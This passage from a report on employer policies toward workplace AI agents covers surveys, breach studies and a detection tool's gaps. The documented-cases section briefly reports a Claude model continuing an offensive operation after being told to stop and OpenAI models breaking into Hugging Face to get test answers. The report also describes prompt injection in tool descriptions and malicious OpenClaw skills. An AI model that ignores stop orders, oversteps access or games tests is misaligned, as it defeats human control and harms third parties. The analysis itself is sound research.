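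Other trials vary access to AI. *AI Tool Use, Take-Up, and Learning* describes a trial at a large technology firm that gave a set of AI tools to randomly chosen sales and support staff. Take-up is one of its outcomes. *Generative AI and the Restructuring of Workplace Collaboration*, which runs from July 2026 to February 2027, compares people working with and without AI, both alone and in teams.

Only one registered trial, *Experimental Evidence of Agentic AI at Work* (Bojinov, 2026), compares ways of providing agents. The plan was to study about 2,000 employees of a large enterprise over ten days in February 2026. The trial compares agents that employees develop from their own knowledge of the work, an agent the company develops centrally, and standard Microsoft Copilot. Its main outcome is the quality of the work, and it also records timing and how much people delegate. The registration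 includes no results. Because every participant completes the tasks with a permitted AI tool, the trial can help an employer choose what to offer, but it can't show what employees would do under a ban.

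## Surveys and interviews of workers under different employer policies

The trials of AI at work leave out employees who face a ban. Researchers can survey them, because employers have already chosen different policies, but employers didn't choose them at random. A bank may ban chatbots because it holds sensitive data, and a marketing agency may encourage them because its staff were using them anyway.

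### Chatbot use under different policies in Denmark

*Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) reports the largest survey of this kind, covering about 25,000 Danish workers at 7,000 workplaces. The researchers ran it with Statistics Denmark in November and December 2024, in 11 occupations where chatbots can save time, including software developers, lawyers, office clerks and teachers. About 22 percent of those invited completed the questionnaire. Everyone who completed it entered a lottery, with a prize that the researchers varied at random from 1,000 to 10,000 kroner. Larger prizes raised the response rate but hardly changed the answers, so the low response rate probably doesn't distort the results much.

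About 43 percent of respondents said their employer encouraged chatbots, and another 21 percent said their employer allowed them. Only 6 percent reported a ban. The rest said there was no policy or they didn't know of one. Bans had been more common soon after ChatGPT came out, and by late 2024 they remained mainly in jobs that involve sensitive data or require factual accuracy, such as financial advice and law.

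Respondents also reported whether their employer had its own "enterprise" chatbot and whether it had arranged training. Humlum and Vestergaard estimated how many people would use chatbots under each combination, holding occupation, age, gender and experience constant. The last two columns below apply the break-even rule from the earlier models: if use rises k-fold, average harm has to fall by more than 1 − 1/k for total harm to fall.

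| What the employer does | Have used a chatbot for work | Use one daily | Cut in harm needed, counting everyone who has used one | Cut needed, counting daily users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None of the three | 41% | 7% | – | – |
| Enterprise chatbot only | 57% | about 8% | 28% | about 10% |
| Training only | 69% | about 9% | 41% | about 21% |
| Encouragement only | 76% | 18% | 46% | 61% |
| All three | 93% | 28% | 56% | 75% |

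An enterprise chatbot that the employer doesn't promote seems to attract mainly occasional users. Daily use rose by less than one percentage point, which could be due to chance. Such a chatbot would lower total harm even if it made AI use only modestly safer. If the employer also trained staff and urged them to use it, the chatbot would have to be much safer to lower total harm.

The relevant column depends on how the harm arises. If each task carries its own risk, as when someone pastes a contract into a chatbot, daily users matter most, and the full package has to cut average harm by three-quarters. If the risk comes from standing access, someone who connects an agent to their mailbox once and forgets about it may be as exposed as someone who uses it every day. For agents, the number of people who have ever connected one may therefore be the better measure.

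Encouragement without an approved tool is the most worrying combination. Among workers whose employers encouraged chatbots, 39 percent had no enterprise chatbot, so they presumably used public ones. In the table, use rises from 41 to 76 percent with encouragement alone, but encouragement does not make each use safer.

These differences may not all be effects of the policies. An employer might buy a chatbot because half its staff already use one. Humlum and Vestergaard found almost the same results after accounting for firms' age, size and productivity and for workers' detailed tasks. Firm characteristics explained only 1.3 percent of the variation in encouragement within occupations, so similar firms often had different policies. But these checks don't account for enthusiastic managers who both encourage chatbots and hire people who like them.

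Workers may also misreport their employer's policy. To reduce this problem, the researchers repeated the analysis using coworkers' reports of whether the employer encouraged chatbots. The difference in use between encouraged and other workers rose from 36 to 73 percentage points. If the second figure is closer to the truth, the table understates how much use rises with encouragement, and approved tools would have to be even safer to offset the added use.

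### Use under a ban

The 41 percent in the first row covers workers whose employers allow chatbots, forbid them or have no policy, as well as workers who don't know the policy, so it is not the rate of use under a ban. Only about one in ten of all workers who weren't encouraged to use chatbots reported a ban.

An earlier version of the study, *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2025), gives a separate estimate for bans, which were associated with a fall in use to roughly one-third of the usual rate. About 60 percent of all respondents had used a chatbot for work, which implies that around 20 percent of those under a ban had done so.

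If more workers use AI when a chatbot is approved than under a ban, the approved chatbot has to be considerably safer to keep total harm from rising. If use rises from 20 to 57 percent, average harm must fall by about 65 percent. If it rises from 20 to 93 percent, average harm must fall by about 78 percent.

We can put these rates into the earlier example of a firm with 1,000 employees, where an unapproved agent causes $500 of damage a year, an approved one causes $100, and four-fifths of those who ignore the ban would switch. If 200 people ignore the ban, total harm is $100,000. An approved channel that brings total use to 570 people lowers the harm to $73,000. If training and encouragement bring use to 930 people, the harm rises to $109,000, slightly more than under the ban. The damage figures are invented and the rates come from chatbots, but the example shows that an employer could offer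 an approved channel and then lose the benefit by promoting it too hard.

The 20 percent could overstate or understate disobedience. The survey asked whether people had ever used a chatbot for work, so it counts those who used one before their employer banned it or in a previous job. But some people may have hidden their use from Statistics Denmark, even though it promised confidentiality. The group under a ban also includes only people who knew about the ban, and some of the 18 percent who didn't know their employer's policy may have been breaking a ban unknowingly.

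The survey didn't ask how employers enforced their bans, so the estimate combines bans that were only written policy with bans enforced by technical blocks. It still gives some support to the view that bans reduce use. Using the survey's 2023 round, Humlum and Vestergaard (2024) also found in *The unequal adoption of ChatGPT exacerbates existing inequalities among workers* that employer restrictions often held back workers who saw potential in ChatGPT.

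Bans also seem to change who uses chatbots. Humlum and Vestergaard found that women were less likely than men in the same occupation to use them, and that about 80 percent of this gap remained under a ban, even though far fewer people used chatbots. If the usual gap is about 11 percentage points, roughly 25 percent of men and 15 percent of women would use chatbots despite a ban. The researchers compare this with an experiment by Carvajal, Franco and Isaksson on Norwegian students, in which much of the gender gap came from men who kept using chatbots after a ban. People who use chatbots despite a ban may therefore be more willing than average to take risks, in which case a ban would reduce harm less than it reduces use.

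A ban that works also prevents workers from saving time with chatbots. In the 2026 paper, chatbot users reported saving an average of about 3 percent of their working hours, or 14 minutes in an eight-hour day. At a firm with 1,000 employees, going from 20 to 57 percent use would add 370 users. If each saved 3 percent, the firm would gain the time of about 11 full-time employees. This is probably an upper limit, because workers may overestimate their savings and the people deterred by a ban may be those who would gain least from chatbots.

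### Whether an approved chatbot replaces ChatGPT

Increased chatbot use would matter less if employees switched from public chatbots to their employer's own. Humlum and Vestergaard asked people which products they used and compared workplaces with and without an enterprise chatbot.

| Employer's chatbot | Use any chatbot weekly | Use ChatGPT weekly | Use Microsoft Copilot weekly |
|---|---|---|---|
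| Customized | 52% | 36% | 18% |
| Standard product | 47% | 30% | 28% |
| None | 29% | 24% | 10% |

ChatGPT was more popular where the employer had its own chatbot, but this doesn't show that employees kept using personal accounts alongside the approved tool. Most customized chatbots were versions of ChatGPT, often little more than a company login and some data protections around OpenAI's model, so an employee who used the approved version could reasonably have answered "ChatGPT". The question didn't separate company accounts from personal ones, which is the difference that matters to an employer.

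The table also doesn't adjust for occupation. Marketing staff and software developers use chatbots more than teachers do and are also more likely to have an enterprise chatbot. So even a perfect measure of personal ChatGPT use might show more of it in workplaces with an approved tool. To measure whether an employer's chatbot replaces personal use, researchers would need to ask the same people about their personal accounts before and after the employer introduced it.

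The figures on people who use several products are slightly more informative. In the 2025 version, 39 percent of those who used Copilot for work every day also used ChatGPT every day, compared with 11 percent of all workers. The survey can't show whether the other 61 percent had stopped using ChatGPT daily or had never done so.

### Rule-breaking and concealment in 47 countries

The Danish survey asked what people used and what their employer allowed. A much wider survey by KPMG and the University of Melbourne, reported in *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), asked directly about misuse. According to TechInformed, it covered 48,000 people in 47 countries between November 2024 and January 2025.

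More than 32,000 of the participants were workers, according to Melbourne Business School's *Media and Events*. Of these, 58 percent intentionally used AI at work, and a third used it at least weekly. Almost half admitted to using it inappropriately, which TechInformed describes as breaking company policy, for example by uploading sensitive information to public tools such as ChatGPT.

HR Grapevine's *Just how widespread is covert AI usage at work?* (2025) reports that 57 percent of employees concealed how they used AI, and that many passed off its output as their own. The 57 percent is probably a share of employees who used AI, not of all employees, because only 58 percent used AI intentionally. On that reading, about a third of all employees concealed their use.

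An employee who presents a ChatGPT draft as their own work is hiding it from a manager or client, but may be using an approved tool that logs every request, in which case the IT department could see the use. The 57 percent figure is therefore a poor estimate of how much AI use is invisible to employers. It fits better with the theory that people hide AI use to protect the credit they get for their work, a motive that an approved channel doesn't remove.

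These headline figures also combine workers under every kind of policy, so they show that rule-breaking is common but not whether it is more common under a ban. Workers whose employer has detailed rules about what they may upload have more rules to break than workers whose employer has no policy, so a high rate of violations could partly reflect stricter employers.

### What surveys ask about bans

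Companies that sell software or advice have published figures on defiance of AI bans. In a survey by the software company Software AG, 46 percent of respondents said they would keep using their own AI tools even if their employer banned them. The accounting and advisory firm EisnerAmper reported that 28 percent would use AI despite a ban. PagerDuty, which sells software for handling IT incidents, reported that 66 percent had used AI tools they believed their employer didn't permit.

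| Survey | Kind of ban | Share who would defy it or had done so |
|---|---|---|
| Software AG | Hypothetical | 46% |
| EisnerAmper | Hypothetical | 28% |
| PagerDuty | One the employee believes exists | 66% |
| Humlum and Vestergaard | One the employee reports, in a separate question from use | about 20% |

Answers about a hypothetical ban have the same weakness as the scenario studies of penalties, since people may not do what they say they would. Someone who says they would ignore a ban may only be expressing annoyance at the idea.

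The PagerDuty figure is the highest partly because "not permitted" covers more than a ban on AI. An employee whose company provides Copilot but forbids personal ChatGPT accounts breaks a rule by opening ChatGPT. In the Danish survey, the same person would probably say that their employer allows chatbots. If 6 percent of Danish respondents faced a ban and a fifth of that group had used a chatbot, only about 1 percent of all respondents reported a ban and had used a chatbot. PagerDuty's 66 percent is therefore better evidence that employees use tools outside an approved list than that two-thirds of them defy outright bans.

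The hypothetical and actual figures may be closer than they look. The Danish estimate implies that use under a ban was about a third of the usual rate. If the 28 and 46 percent refer to people who already use AI, one figure is slightly below that third and the other is above it. A ban would then stop more than half of users, while a large minority would continue. That would contradict both the claim that bans don't work and the claim that they solve the problem.

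One claim in circulation is that unauthorized AI use fell by 89 percent at a health system that replaced its ban with approved tools. Because it concerns a real change of policy, this would be the most direct evidence available for an approved channel. However, no primary source seems to exist, and without one nobody can check what the health system counted or how.

The definition alone could produce the 89 percent fall. If the health system approved a chatbot that its staff were already using, that use became authorized without anyone changing their behaviour. The number of people using AI could also have risen, so even a genuine fall of 89 percent wouldn't show whether total harm went up or down, and employers shouldn't base a decision on this figure.

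### Why staff at infrastructure operators use shadow AI

Surveys give little sense of why people keep using their own tools once an approved one exists. To find out, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues (2026), in *From Frontier to Shadow AI*, interviewed 32 people at 27 Australian organizations that provide energy, water or communications. The interviews took place between December 2025 and April 2026, mostly with executives, senior managers and heads of technology. These organizations work under strict security laws, so we might expect them to have unusually little shadow AI.

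Leaders at 26 of the 27 organizations described it as common. One guessed that "close to 80 or 90% of people" did it. Staff mostly used public chatbots to draft and summarize documents, look up regulations and help with code. One interviewee had used an unapproved tool to prepare a technical report.

The leaders gave mostly practical reasons. Public tools save time and are already on people's phones, while approved tools have to be budgeted for, and some operators plan their budgets five years ahead. Some internal databases dated from the 1980s, and employees found it easier to ask an outside chatbot than to search them. Executives' enthusiastic talk about AI also gave the impression that experiments were welcome, regardless of the written policy. An employer can address some of these causes without settling the argument over bans, for instance by approving tools faster.

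Many of the organizations had introduced an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. Leaders thought this reduced the risk, but staff went on using public chatbots as well. Some employees found that the approved tool lacked features or was hard to get. Others had got into the habit of using public chatbots before any policy existed. These interviews are better evidence of continued unapproved use than the Danish product figures, because the interviewers asked about it specifically. But they don't show how many employees did this, and leaders were describing other people's behaviour.

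Several organizations combined the two policies by offering an approved tool first and restricting public ones afterwards. One leader said of public chatbots, "we'll probably block it after we've given them a corporate-sanctioned version". This order gives employees an alternative when the block begins. It also lets the employer see how many people switch voluntarily, although Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues don't report any such counts.

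The one organization that reported no shadow AI had comprehensively blocked unapproved tools soon after ChatGPT became popular. Bans may work best before people form habits, or staff may have moved to their phones, where the organization can't see them. Leaders elsewhere expected blocking to push staff onto their phones, and some chose to monitor public tools instead so that they could still talk to the people using them. The interviews can't distinguish between these explanations, because the organization would observe no shadow AI in either case.

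One organization's data-loss software raised more than 1,300 alerts in a month, and monitoring at another showed large numbers of documents going into ChatGPT. Monitoring at a third revealed that staff had breached privacy by sharing code that contained personal information. Leaders generally described the consequences as minor, and nobody reported a serious disruption. But they had little reason to look for gradual damage, and Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues warn that a run of harmless incidents can make an organization tolerate a practice it has never assessed.

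Approved tools also caused problems. Suppliers added AI features to software the organization had already approved, sometimes without clear notice. One participant described an AI analysis that could reveal a colleague's pay without breaking any access rule. Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues explain that AI can combine data an employee is allowed to see and infer things the access rules were meant to keep private. An approved agent that searches company files could do the same. If an employer doesn't consider what an agent could infer from the files it can open, average harm may fall less than the employer expects.

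### From chatbots to agents

These surveys provide little evidence about agents. The Danish questionnaire defined chatbots as AI that reads and writes text, and Humlum and Vestergaard collected the responses a year before the first version of OpenClaw came out. The KPMG and vendor figures cover AI tools in general, so they don't distinguish between someone who lets a program control their mailbox and someone who asks ChatGPT for a synonym.

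The rates could be higher or lower for agents. Installing an agent takes more effort and nerve than opening a website, so fewer people may do it under any policy. More employees would then be left to start once an agent is approved, and approval could increase use by more than the Danish figures suggest. But people who have built an agent around their own work may be more reluctant to give it up if their employer bans it or offers a company version.

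The Australian interviews covered agents and took place while OpenClaw was spreading. Participants reported no unapproved agents. One said his organization was not seeing agent platforms at all, and another described AI use at their organization as "very casual shadow AI". At least one organization had turned off agent features in its tools.

The leaders could report only what they had noticed. Some also said that administrators "can install anything" and that technical staff deployed tools without asking. At one organization, employees had built their own AI document search systems, and management found out only when the builders wanted to share them. Management may never find out about an agent that one person runs for their own convenience, since that person may have no reason to share it.

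## Measurements of unapproved agents and the incidents they cause

Agents leave traces on the computers they run on, so employers can search for those traces instead of asking staff, who may not disclose what they use. Surveys of breached companies give some idea of the damage unapproved agents cause, although most cover AI tools in general.

### How to find an agent on a laptop

Canale and Soulis built Agent Detector, an open-source program for employer-managed Windows laptops. Once an hour, it reads information Windows already holds, such as which programs are running, which outside addresses they are connected to and what software is installed. It also checks settings files that list MCP servers. It does not read prompts or documents.

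Commercial agents are fairly easy to find. On Canale's computer, the coding agent Claude Code left a named program, an editor extension, settings folders and a history of recent use. But a home-made agent can be a few dozen lines of Python, and Windows then records only that Python ran. The only traces one such script left were a connection to a language model and the command shell it used to run commands.

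Security software often detects unknown programs by their behaviour. An agent typically keeps a connection open to an outside service and runs commands between messages, but so do many everyday developer tools. Canale and Soulis call two programs *behavioural twins* if they act identically but connect to different services. For example, one script contacts Anthropic's model and runs commands, while its twin contacts a public index of Python packages and runs the same commands. A rule based only on the pattern of programs and connections has to flag both or neither.

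Agent Detector first looks up the service a program connects to in a catalogue of 184 entries for AI services. It reports a probable agent when the program is connected to a language model and has also started a shell, either directly or through another program. It requires both because a chatbot could account for the connection alone and a developer for the shell alone.

Identifying the service is the hard part. Anthropic publishes a range of internet addresses that only its own service uses, so a connection to one of them is enough to identify it. OpenAI and several other providers share addresses with unrelated websites. For these, the detector depends on the DNS cache, a temporary list of website names that Windows has recently looked up. Entries for these providers expire within one to five minutes, after which the detector can no longer tell which service the connection goes to.

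### Results of the test

Canale and Soulis tested Agent Detector on one computer with 12 synthetic agents and nine harmless workloads, three of which were behavioural twins. They also included three AI components that are not agents by themselves, such as an MCP server running alone. They ran every test five times and compared Agent Detector with three simpler methods. The synthetic agents imitated the traces of real agents by contacting real services with invalid keys and running harmless commands, but they did no actual work.

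| Method | Agents found, out of 12 | Harmless workloads flagged, out of 9 | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of known program names | 0 | 0 | – |
| Behaviour of script-running programs only | 9 | 4 | 0.69 |
| Behaviour of any program | 10 | 4 | 0.71 |
| Agent Detector | 12 | 0 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of flagged programs that were agents. It excludes the three components, all of which Agent Detector found. A program counts as found or flagged if it was found or flagged in at least three of the five runs. Both behaviour rules flagged all three twins and an ordinary software installation. They missed an agent that used a model running on the same computer and one that controlled a browser instead of a shell.

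Agent Detector's perfect score overstates how reliable it is. It found two of the agents in only three of five runs, and when the researchers repeated the test with administrator rights, it missed one of those two every time. They had also corrected two of its rules after seeing earlier results from the same test. Because the test included so few programs, the 95 percent confidence interval for the detector's precision runs from 74 to 100 percent and overlaps those for the behaviour rules. The test is good evidence that knowing the service helps separate an agent from its twin, but it can't show how often the detector would succeed in a real company.

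Each scan also ran within seconds of an agent starting, which made detection easier. In a separate experiment, agents using four providers with shared addresses stayed connected for six minutes. The detector could not identify any of their connections after the first five minutes, so an hourly scan would usually miss a home-made agent of this kind.

Another experiment used an agent that called Anthropic's model every ten seconds and closed the connection between calls. The detector found it in 15 of 40 scans (38 percent) run at random moments. If each hourly scan had the same independent chance of success, an agent that worked for five hours would have about a 90 percent chance of being detected. An agent that worked for ten minutes a day would have only about a 6 percent chance of being detected on any given day.

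The detector completely missed one agent that ran for only five seconds, one inside a Linux system running on the Windows computer, and one that reached its model through an intermediary not in the catalogue. The catalogue also had no entry for OpenClaw, so only the general rules could find it. Microsoft's Defender security software lists OpenClaw among the agents it can detect, but Canale and Soulis point out that Defender searches for named products, so it would miss home-made agents.

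None of these results measures visibility. Estimating it would require knowing how many agents employees actually run. Canale and Soulis propose running the detector silently on a group of employees' laptops for a few weeks. That would show how many agents it finds and how often it raises false alarms, but it would miss agents on home computers.

### The case for informing users instead of blocking them

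When Agent Detector finds an unapproved agent, it opens a window that lists the AI tools on the computer, shows which ones the company has approved and links to the company's policy. The user has to tick a box to close the window. The program records this acknowledgement under the user's identity and reopens the window every hour for as long as it detects the agent, but it never stops the agent from running.

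Canale and Soulis give three reasons for this design. They expect blocking to push people toward personal devices or websites, where the company can no longer see even part of what they do. They think most employees act in good faith and need to hear that a policy exists, what the approved alternatives are and whom to ask. They also think existing tools should do the blocking, and those tools can use the detector's findings.

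The first reason is plausible but untested, because the researchers did not compare blocking with informing. The Dutch study of shadow IT gives it some support, since a manager there described colleagues picking up their phones when the company blocked a website. In the crowd-work experiment, however, use fell most when workers faced both a request not to use AI and a technical obstacle. Blocking may therefore both reduce use and displace some of it.

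A notice could also cause displacement. An employee who receives one learns that the company has found their agent, has not approved it and is keeping a record. If they fear punishment, they could move the agent to a home computer, just as they might if the company blocked it. Silent scanning avoids this, and Canale and Soulis recommend it as a first phase, but an employer can't always keep monitoring secret. French law, for instance, requires employers to tell staff about monitoring tools before using them to collect personal information.

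The second reason has better support. Fewer than half of the employees interviewed in the Dutch study knew their firm's policy on shadow IT, so many people could learn something new from a notice. They will probably learn less from it the tenth time. Claude Code users caught fewer dangerous commands as they saw more prompts, and employees could similarly start to dismiss a window that returns every hour. The researchers recognize this risk and suggest measuring how often the notice should appear.

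Informing owners also leaves the agent running with the same access. Suppose a company finds 100 unapproved agents, each with a different owner. Each agent causes one unit of harm a year, or two if its owner moves it home. If the company blocks the agents, 60 owners stop and 40 move theirs home, causing 80 units of harm. If it shows a notice instead, 30 stop, ten move their agents home and 60 carry on, again causing 80 units. After the notice, though, the company still knows about 60 of the 70 remaining agents and can narrow their access or offer their owners something safer.

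With these invented numbers, informing is better only if the company acts on what it finds. If the notice persuaded 20 people to stop instead of 30, total harm would be 90 units. A company could compare the actual effects by randomly assigning departments to silent scanning, notices or blocking. It would also have to watch for displacement, for example by counting logins to company accounts from unmanaged computers.

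### What scans of developers' machines show

The most widely quoted figures on agent tools come from Snyk, which sells security software to developers. Snyk's *What nearly 10,000 developer environments reveal about agentic development risk* (2026) reports that 50.8 percent of developers had at least one MCP server installed and 43 percent ran two or more AI coding tools. The data came from the developers' machines rather than a questionnaire, so they don't depend on honest answers.

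Snyk's figures come from scans of software developers' machines. Developers have more use for MCP servers than most employees, so the share of accountants or sales staff with one could be far lower. Some of the developers were early users of Snyk's own product for securing coding agents, and Snyk doesn't explain how it recruited the rest. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that the company used the figures to support a product launch.

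The scan also doesn't show which tools employers had approved. Many companies pay for coding agents and expect developers to connect them to other systems. Canale and Soulis cite the report as finding MCP servers outside companies' central inventories, but Snyk says only that servers "may be" installed outside them. The 50.8 percent therefore measures how common these connections are among developers, and the unapproved share is unknown.

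About one in seven developers with an MCP server had at least one security problem in their setup, and one in 12 had a serious one, or about 4 percent of all developers scanned. Snyk also found 392 cases of prompt injection in the descriptions agents use to learn what a tool does. These are opportunities for attack rather than incidents, and Snyk's *Inside the Agentic Development Supply Chain* (2026) describes them as exposure already present "before any specific attack has been attempted".

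Snyk also claims, in *Enterprises Are Blind to Two-Thirds of Their Own AI Attack Surface* (2026), that security teams know about only a third of their organization's AI. Canale and Soulis repeat the claim as evidence that companies fail to find most unapproved tools. The figure would be the best available estimate of how much of their organization's AI security teams know about if it were a direct measurement.

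But Snyk calculated it from the contents of its customers' code. According to Virtualization Review's *Snyk Finds Agentic AI Stacks Outgrowing Model Inventories* (2026), a scan of about 1.39 million code repositories found an average of 0.080 AI models per repository. When Snyk also counted MCP servers, datasets, agent frameworks and other supporting parts, the average rose to 0.241 components. Models were therefore about a third of the total:

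0.080 ÷ 0.241 ≈ 0.33

The conclusion about security teams follows only if those teams know about every model and nothing else. Snyk's executives say the conclusion matches what security leaders tell them, but the calculation includes no data on what those leaders know. The scan covered software that companies were building, so it would miss an agent that an employee runs privately on a laptop. An employer can't use the figure to estimate how many unapproved agents it has.

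### IBM's study of breached organizations

The usual source on harm is IBM's *Cost of a Data Breach Report 2025*. The Ponemon Institute, a research firm, interviewed 3,470 people for the report at 600 organizations that had suffered a data breach between March 2024 and February 2025. Twenty percent of the organizations said they had experienced a security incident involving shadow AI, 69 percent said they had not, and 11 percent were unsure.

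Some of the incidents that the report describes as breaches due to shadow AI may have been minor. Only 44 percent of the affected organizations, or about 9 percent of the whole sample, said the incident had compromised data. IBM defines shadow AI as any use of AI without the employer's approval or oversight, so the incidents include text pasted into chatbots as well as anything an agent did.

An employer can't treat the 20 percent figure as its own chance of an incident, because every organization in the study had already suffered a breach. If 100 of 10,000 companies have a breach in a year and shadow AI plays a part in 20 of those breaches, it affects 0.2 percent of all the companies. If 1,000 of them have a breach and shadow AI plays a part in 200, it affects 2 percent. A study of breached companies would report 20 percent in both cases.

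The study also can't show whether shadow AI makes a breach more likely, because it didn't measure shadow AI at similar companies that had no breach. The same problem affects IBM's finding that 63 percent of breached organizations had no finished policy on AI. If 63 percent of other organizations also lacked one, there would be no association between lacking a policy and being breached.

The 20 percent could also be too low, because many organizations had no way of knowing that shadow AI was involved. Only 37 percent had a policy for managing AI or detecting shadow AI, and only about a third of those, or roughly one organization in eight overall, regularly checked for unapproved tools.

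### The extra cost of heavy shadow AI use

IBM also reports that breaches cost an average of $4.74 million at organizations with a lot of shadow AI and $4.07 million at those with little or none, a difference of $670,000. In a separate comparison, breaches that involved shadow AI cost $200,000 more than the average for all breaches.

Neither figure shows that shadow AI caused the extra cost. Organizations with a lot of it may be larger, hold more customer data or have weaker security. IBM found a cost gap of $740,000 between organizations with complex security systems and those with simple ones, and one of $1.57 million between those with a severe shortage of security staff and those with a mild one or none. A company that is short of security staff may be slow to contain a breach and fail to notice unapproved AI. Its costs would then count in both the staffing and the shadow AI comparisons,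 even if the AI had nothing to do with the breach.

In IBM's report, shadow AI is associated with costs about $200,000 higher, and the adoption of AI tools in general with costs about $194,000 higher. If both factors caused these increases, an employer would save almost nothing by replacing unapproved tools with approved ones. More likely, both figures partly reflect what kinds of organizations use a lot of AI.

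IBM acknowledges most of these limits. Its researchers did not choose organizations at random, so they can't calculate margins of error, and they left out some characteristics that might explain the results. They also included only breaches of between 2,960 and 113,620 records. The average therefore doesn't reflect the rare, very large breaches that could matter most to an employer choosing a policy.

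The report offers weak evidence that unapproved tools let a theft last longer. Organizations took an average of 247 days to find and contain a breach involving shadow AI, compared with 241 days for all breaches. But the 247-day average leaves out any breach in which nobody discovered the unapproved tool.

### Approved AI in the same study

In the 2025 study, incidents involving AI that the organization had authorized were less common than incidents involving shadow AI and had somewhat milder consequences.

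| | Shadow AI | Authorized AI |
|---|---|---|
| Organizations reporting an incident | 20% | 13% |
| Of those, data compromised or accessed without permission | 44% | 31% |
| Of those, operations disrupted | 39% | 31% |
| Of those, reputation damaged | 23% | 17% |

IBM did not measure how much employees used authorized and shadow AI, so the first row can't show which is safer. If employees used both equally, shadow AI would have caused about one and a half times as many incidents per unit of use. If they used authorized AI three times as much as shadow AI, the ratio would be more than four and a half. If they used shadow AI twice as much as authorized AI, authorized AI would have caused more incidents per unit of use.

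The comparison does show that approval alone is not enough. Of the organizations that had an incident involving their own AI models or applications, 97 percent said they had lacked proper access controls for them. The most common cause was a compromised app, plug-in or other connection from a supplier. An employer can address both weaknesses by giving its approved channel a list of permitted tools and narrow access, but not by merely buying a company chatbot or agent and announcing it to staff.

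### The 2026 edition

IBM published the next edition in July 2026, covering 602 organizations with breaches between March 2025 and February 2026. The average cost of a breach rose to $4.99 million (IBM, 2026). Cybersecurity Dive (2026) reports that the share of security incidents involving shadow AI more than doubled to 43 percent and that their average cost also rose. More than two-thirds of the organizations had no process for limiting shadow AI, slightly more than the year before.

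The increase could have several causes. Employees used AI more, so incidents would have risen even if each use had stayed equally risky. Investigators may also have become more likely to look for AI after a breach. Ponemon recruits a different set of organizations every year, so part of the increase may come from differences between the samples.

OpenClaw can explain very little of it. The program became popular at the end of January 2026, about a month before the study period ended, and a breach usually takes months to discover. The next edition will be the first that could include many incidents involving personal agents.

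IBM's 2026 edition, *AI‑powered adversaries and the enterprise risk challenge*, has a more useful comparison for designing an approved channel. About 20 percent of the organizations reported an attack on their AI models or applications, and 92 percent of those lacked proper access controls. In the whole sample, 40 percent used access controls on AI models and data. If both figures refer to the same controls, about 4 percent of organizations with controls reported an attack, compared with about 31 percent of those without.

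A difference that large supports the case for technical limits, but it probably overstates their effect. An organization that has just suffered an attack is likely to judge its own controls inadequate, and organizations with good access controls probably also have better security in other respects. Even a much smaller effect would matter, because an approved channel can reduce total harm only if its limits work.

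### Security flaws in OpenClaw

OpenClaw has had more scrutiny than any other personal agent. By April 2026, public trackers listed more than 100 security advisories for it, including nine added in four days in March, according to Li, Shu and colleagues (2026), in *ASTELD*. One flaw, rated 8.8 out of 10 for severity, allowed cross-site WebSocket hijacking, in which a malicious web page abuses a connection that a program trusts. Another let attackers gain privileges they should not have had.

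The marketplace for skills was also dangerous. In its first audit, Koi found that 341 of the 2,857 skills then available, about 12 percent, were malicious. Later reports put the number of malicious skills at 1,184. These skills did not need to exploit a flaw in OpenClaw, because users installed them voluntarily and the marketplace did not require code review beforehand.

Li and colleagues argue that OpenClaw's worst weaknesses came from the same features that made it easy to use, such as its chat interface and open marketplace. They compared eight agent platforms and found none that both ran on the user's own machine and was secure enough for a large company. An employer that wants to approve this type of agent may therefore have to add the missing protections itself, as Singapore's guidance recommends.

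A count of flaws doesn't measure harm, because popular programs attract more researchers and so get more advisories, and users who install updates quickly may avoid most of the danger. Scans for OpenClaw control pages exposed to the internet are also limited. They can count exposed installations, but they don't show whether an employee connected one to a work account or whether an intruder got in.

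Evidence of actual damage is harder to find. *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans*, an entry in the OECD's database of AI incidents, states that OpenClaw's weaknesses have led to stolen credentials and malware infections. But the entry names no victim and its text is labeled as AI-generated, so it is a poor basis for estimating how many employers have suffered losses.

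### Documented cases

The Vercel breach is one of the clearest cases of an unapproved agent service harming a company. It began with a theft at Context.ai, so scanning the employee's laptop for running agents might not have revealed the danger. Reviewing the outside applications connected to company accounts would have been more likely to reveal it.

Agents that organizations chose to run have also caused well-documented failures, including the in-house agent at Meta that posted an answer without approval. Some of the most serious failures happened at AI companies. Virtualization Review mentions a Claude model that continued an offensive operation after someone told it to stop, and OpenAI models that broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, while looking for the answers to a cybersecurity test.

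These cases can't show whether approved agents fail more or less often than unapproved ones. AI companies deliberately put their models in difficult situations and publish failures that an ordinary employer might not disclose. An employee who runs an unapproved agent has even less reason to report an accident, so unapproved agents could cause many more incidents than the public record suggests.

None of these studies compares incident rates at organizations that ban agents with rates at organizations that offer an approved channel. IBM comes closest, because it recorded which breached organizations had AI governance policies and found that their breaches cost about $147,000 less than average. But such a policy could either ban AI tools or approve them, and the figure measures the cost of breaches, not their likelihood.

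## Company and government policies on agents since January 2026

IBM's averages combine policies that ban AI with policies that approve it, while individual companies' decisions show what each policy covered, how long it lasted and what replaced it. The longest example is Samsung Electronics, which banned outside chatbots in 2023 and approved three of them in 2026.

### Samsung's ban on chatbots

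In early 2023, Samsung let its engineers use ChatGPT to help fix source code. *Samsung bans AI chatbots after leak* (Jo, 2023) reports that its chip division then found three cases of engineers uploading sensitive company information. *Samsung threatens to fire employees if they leak data to A.I. chatbots* (Gordon, 2023) describes one employee who pasted in confidential source code while trying to repair a database, and another who submitted an entire meeting to get minutes quickly.

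The strictest rule applied to a different division, which makes phones and home appliances. Kim (2023), in *Spooked by data leak, Samsung bans use of ChatGPT, other AI tools*, quotes the memo of 28 April, which barred staff there from using ChatGPT, Google's Bard or Microsoft's Bing chatbot on computers, tablets or phones at work. Outside work they could still use chatbots, but could not enter company information or personal information related to their jobs. The chip division, which had found the three leaks, cut back its use of chatbots without banning them entirely.

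Samsung warned that breaking its security policies could lead to dismissal, and it took steps to bar the tools from company devices. This enforced the ban in the office, but Samsung could hardly check what employees typed at home. The company called the restriction temporary and promised its own tools for translation, summaries and programming. It later encouraged staff to use Gauss, its in-house AI platform.

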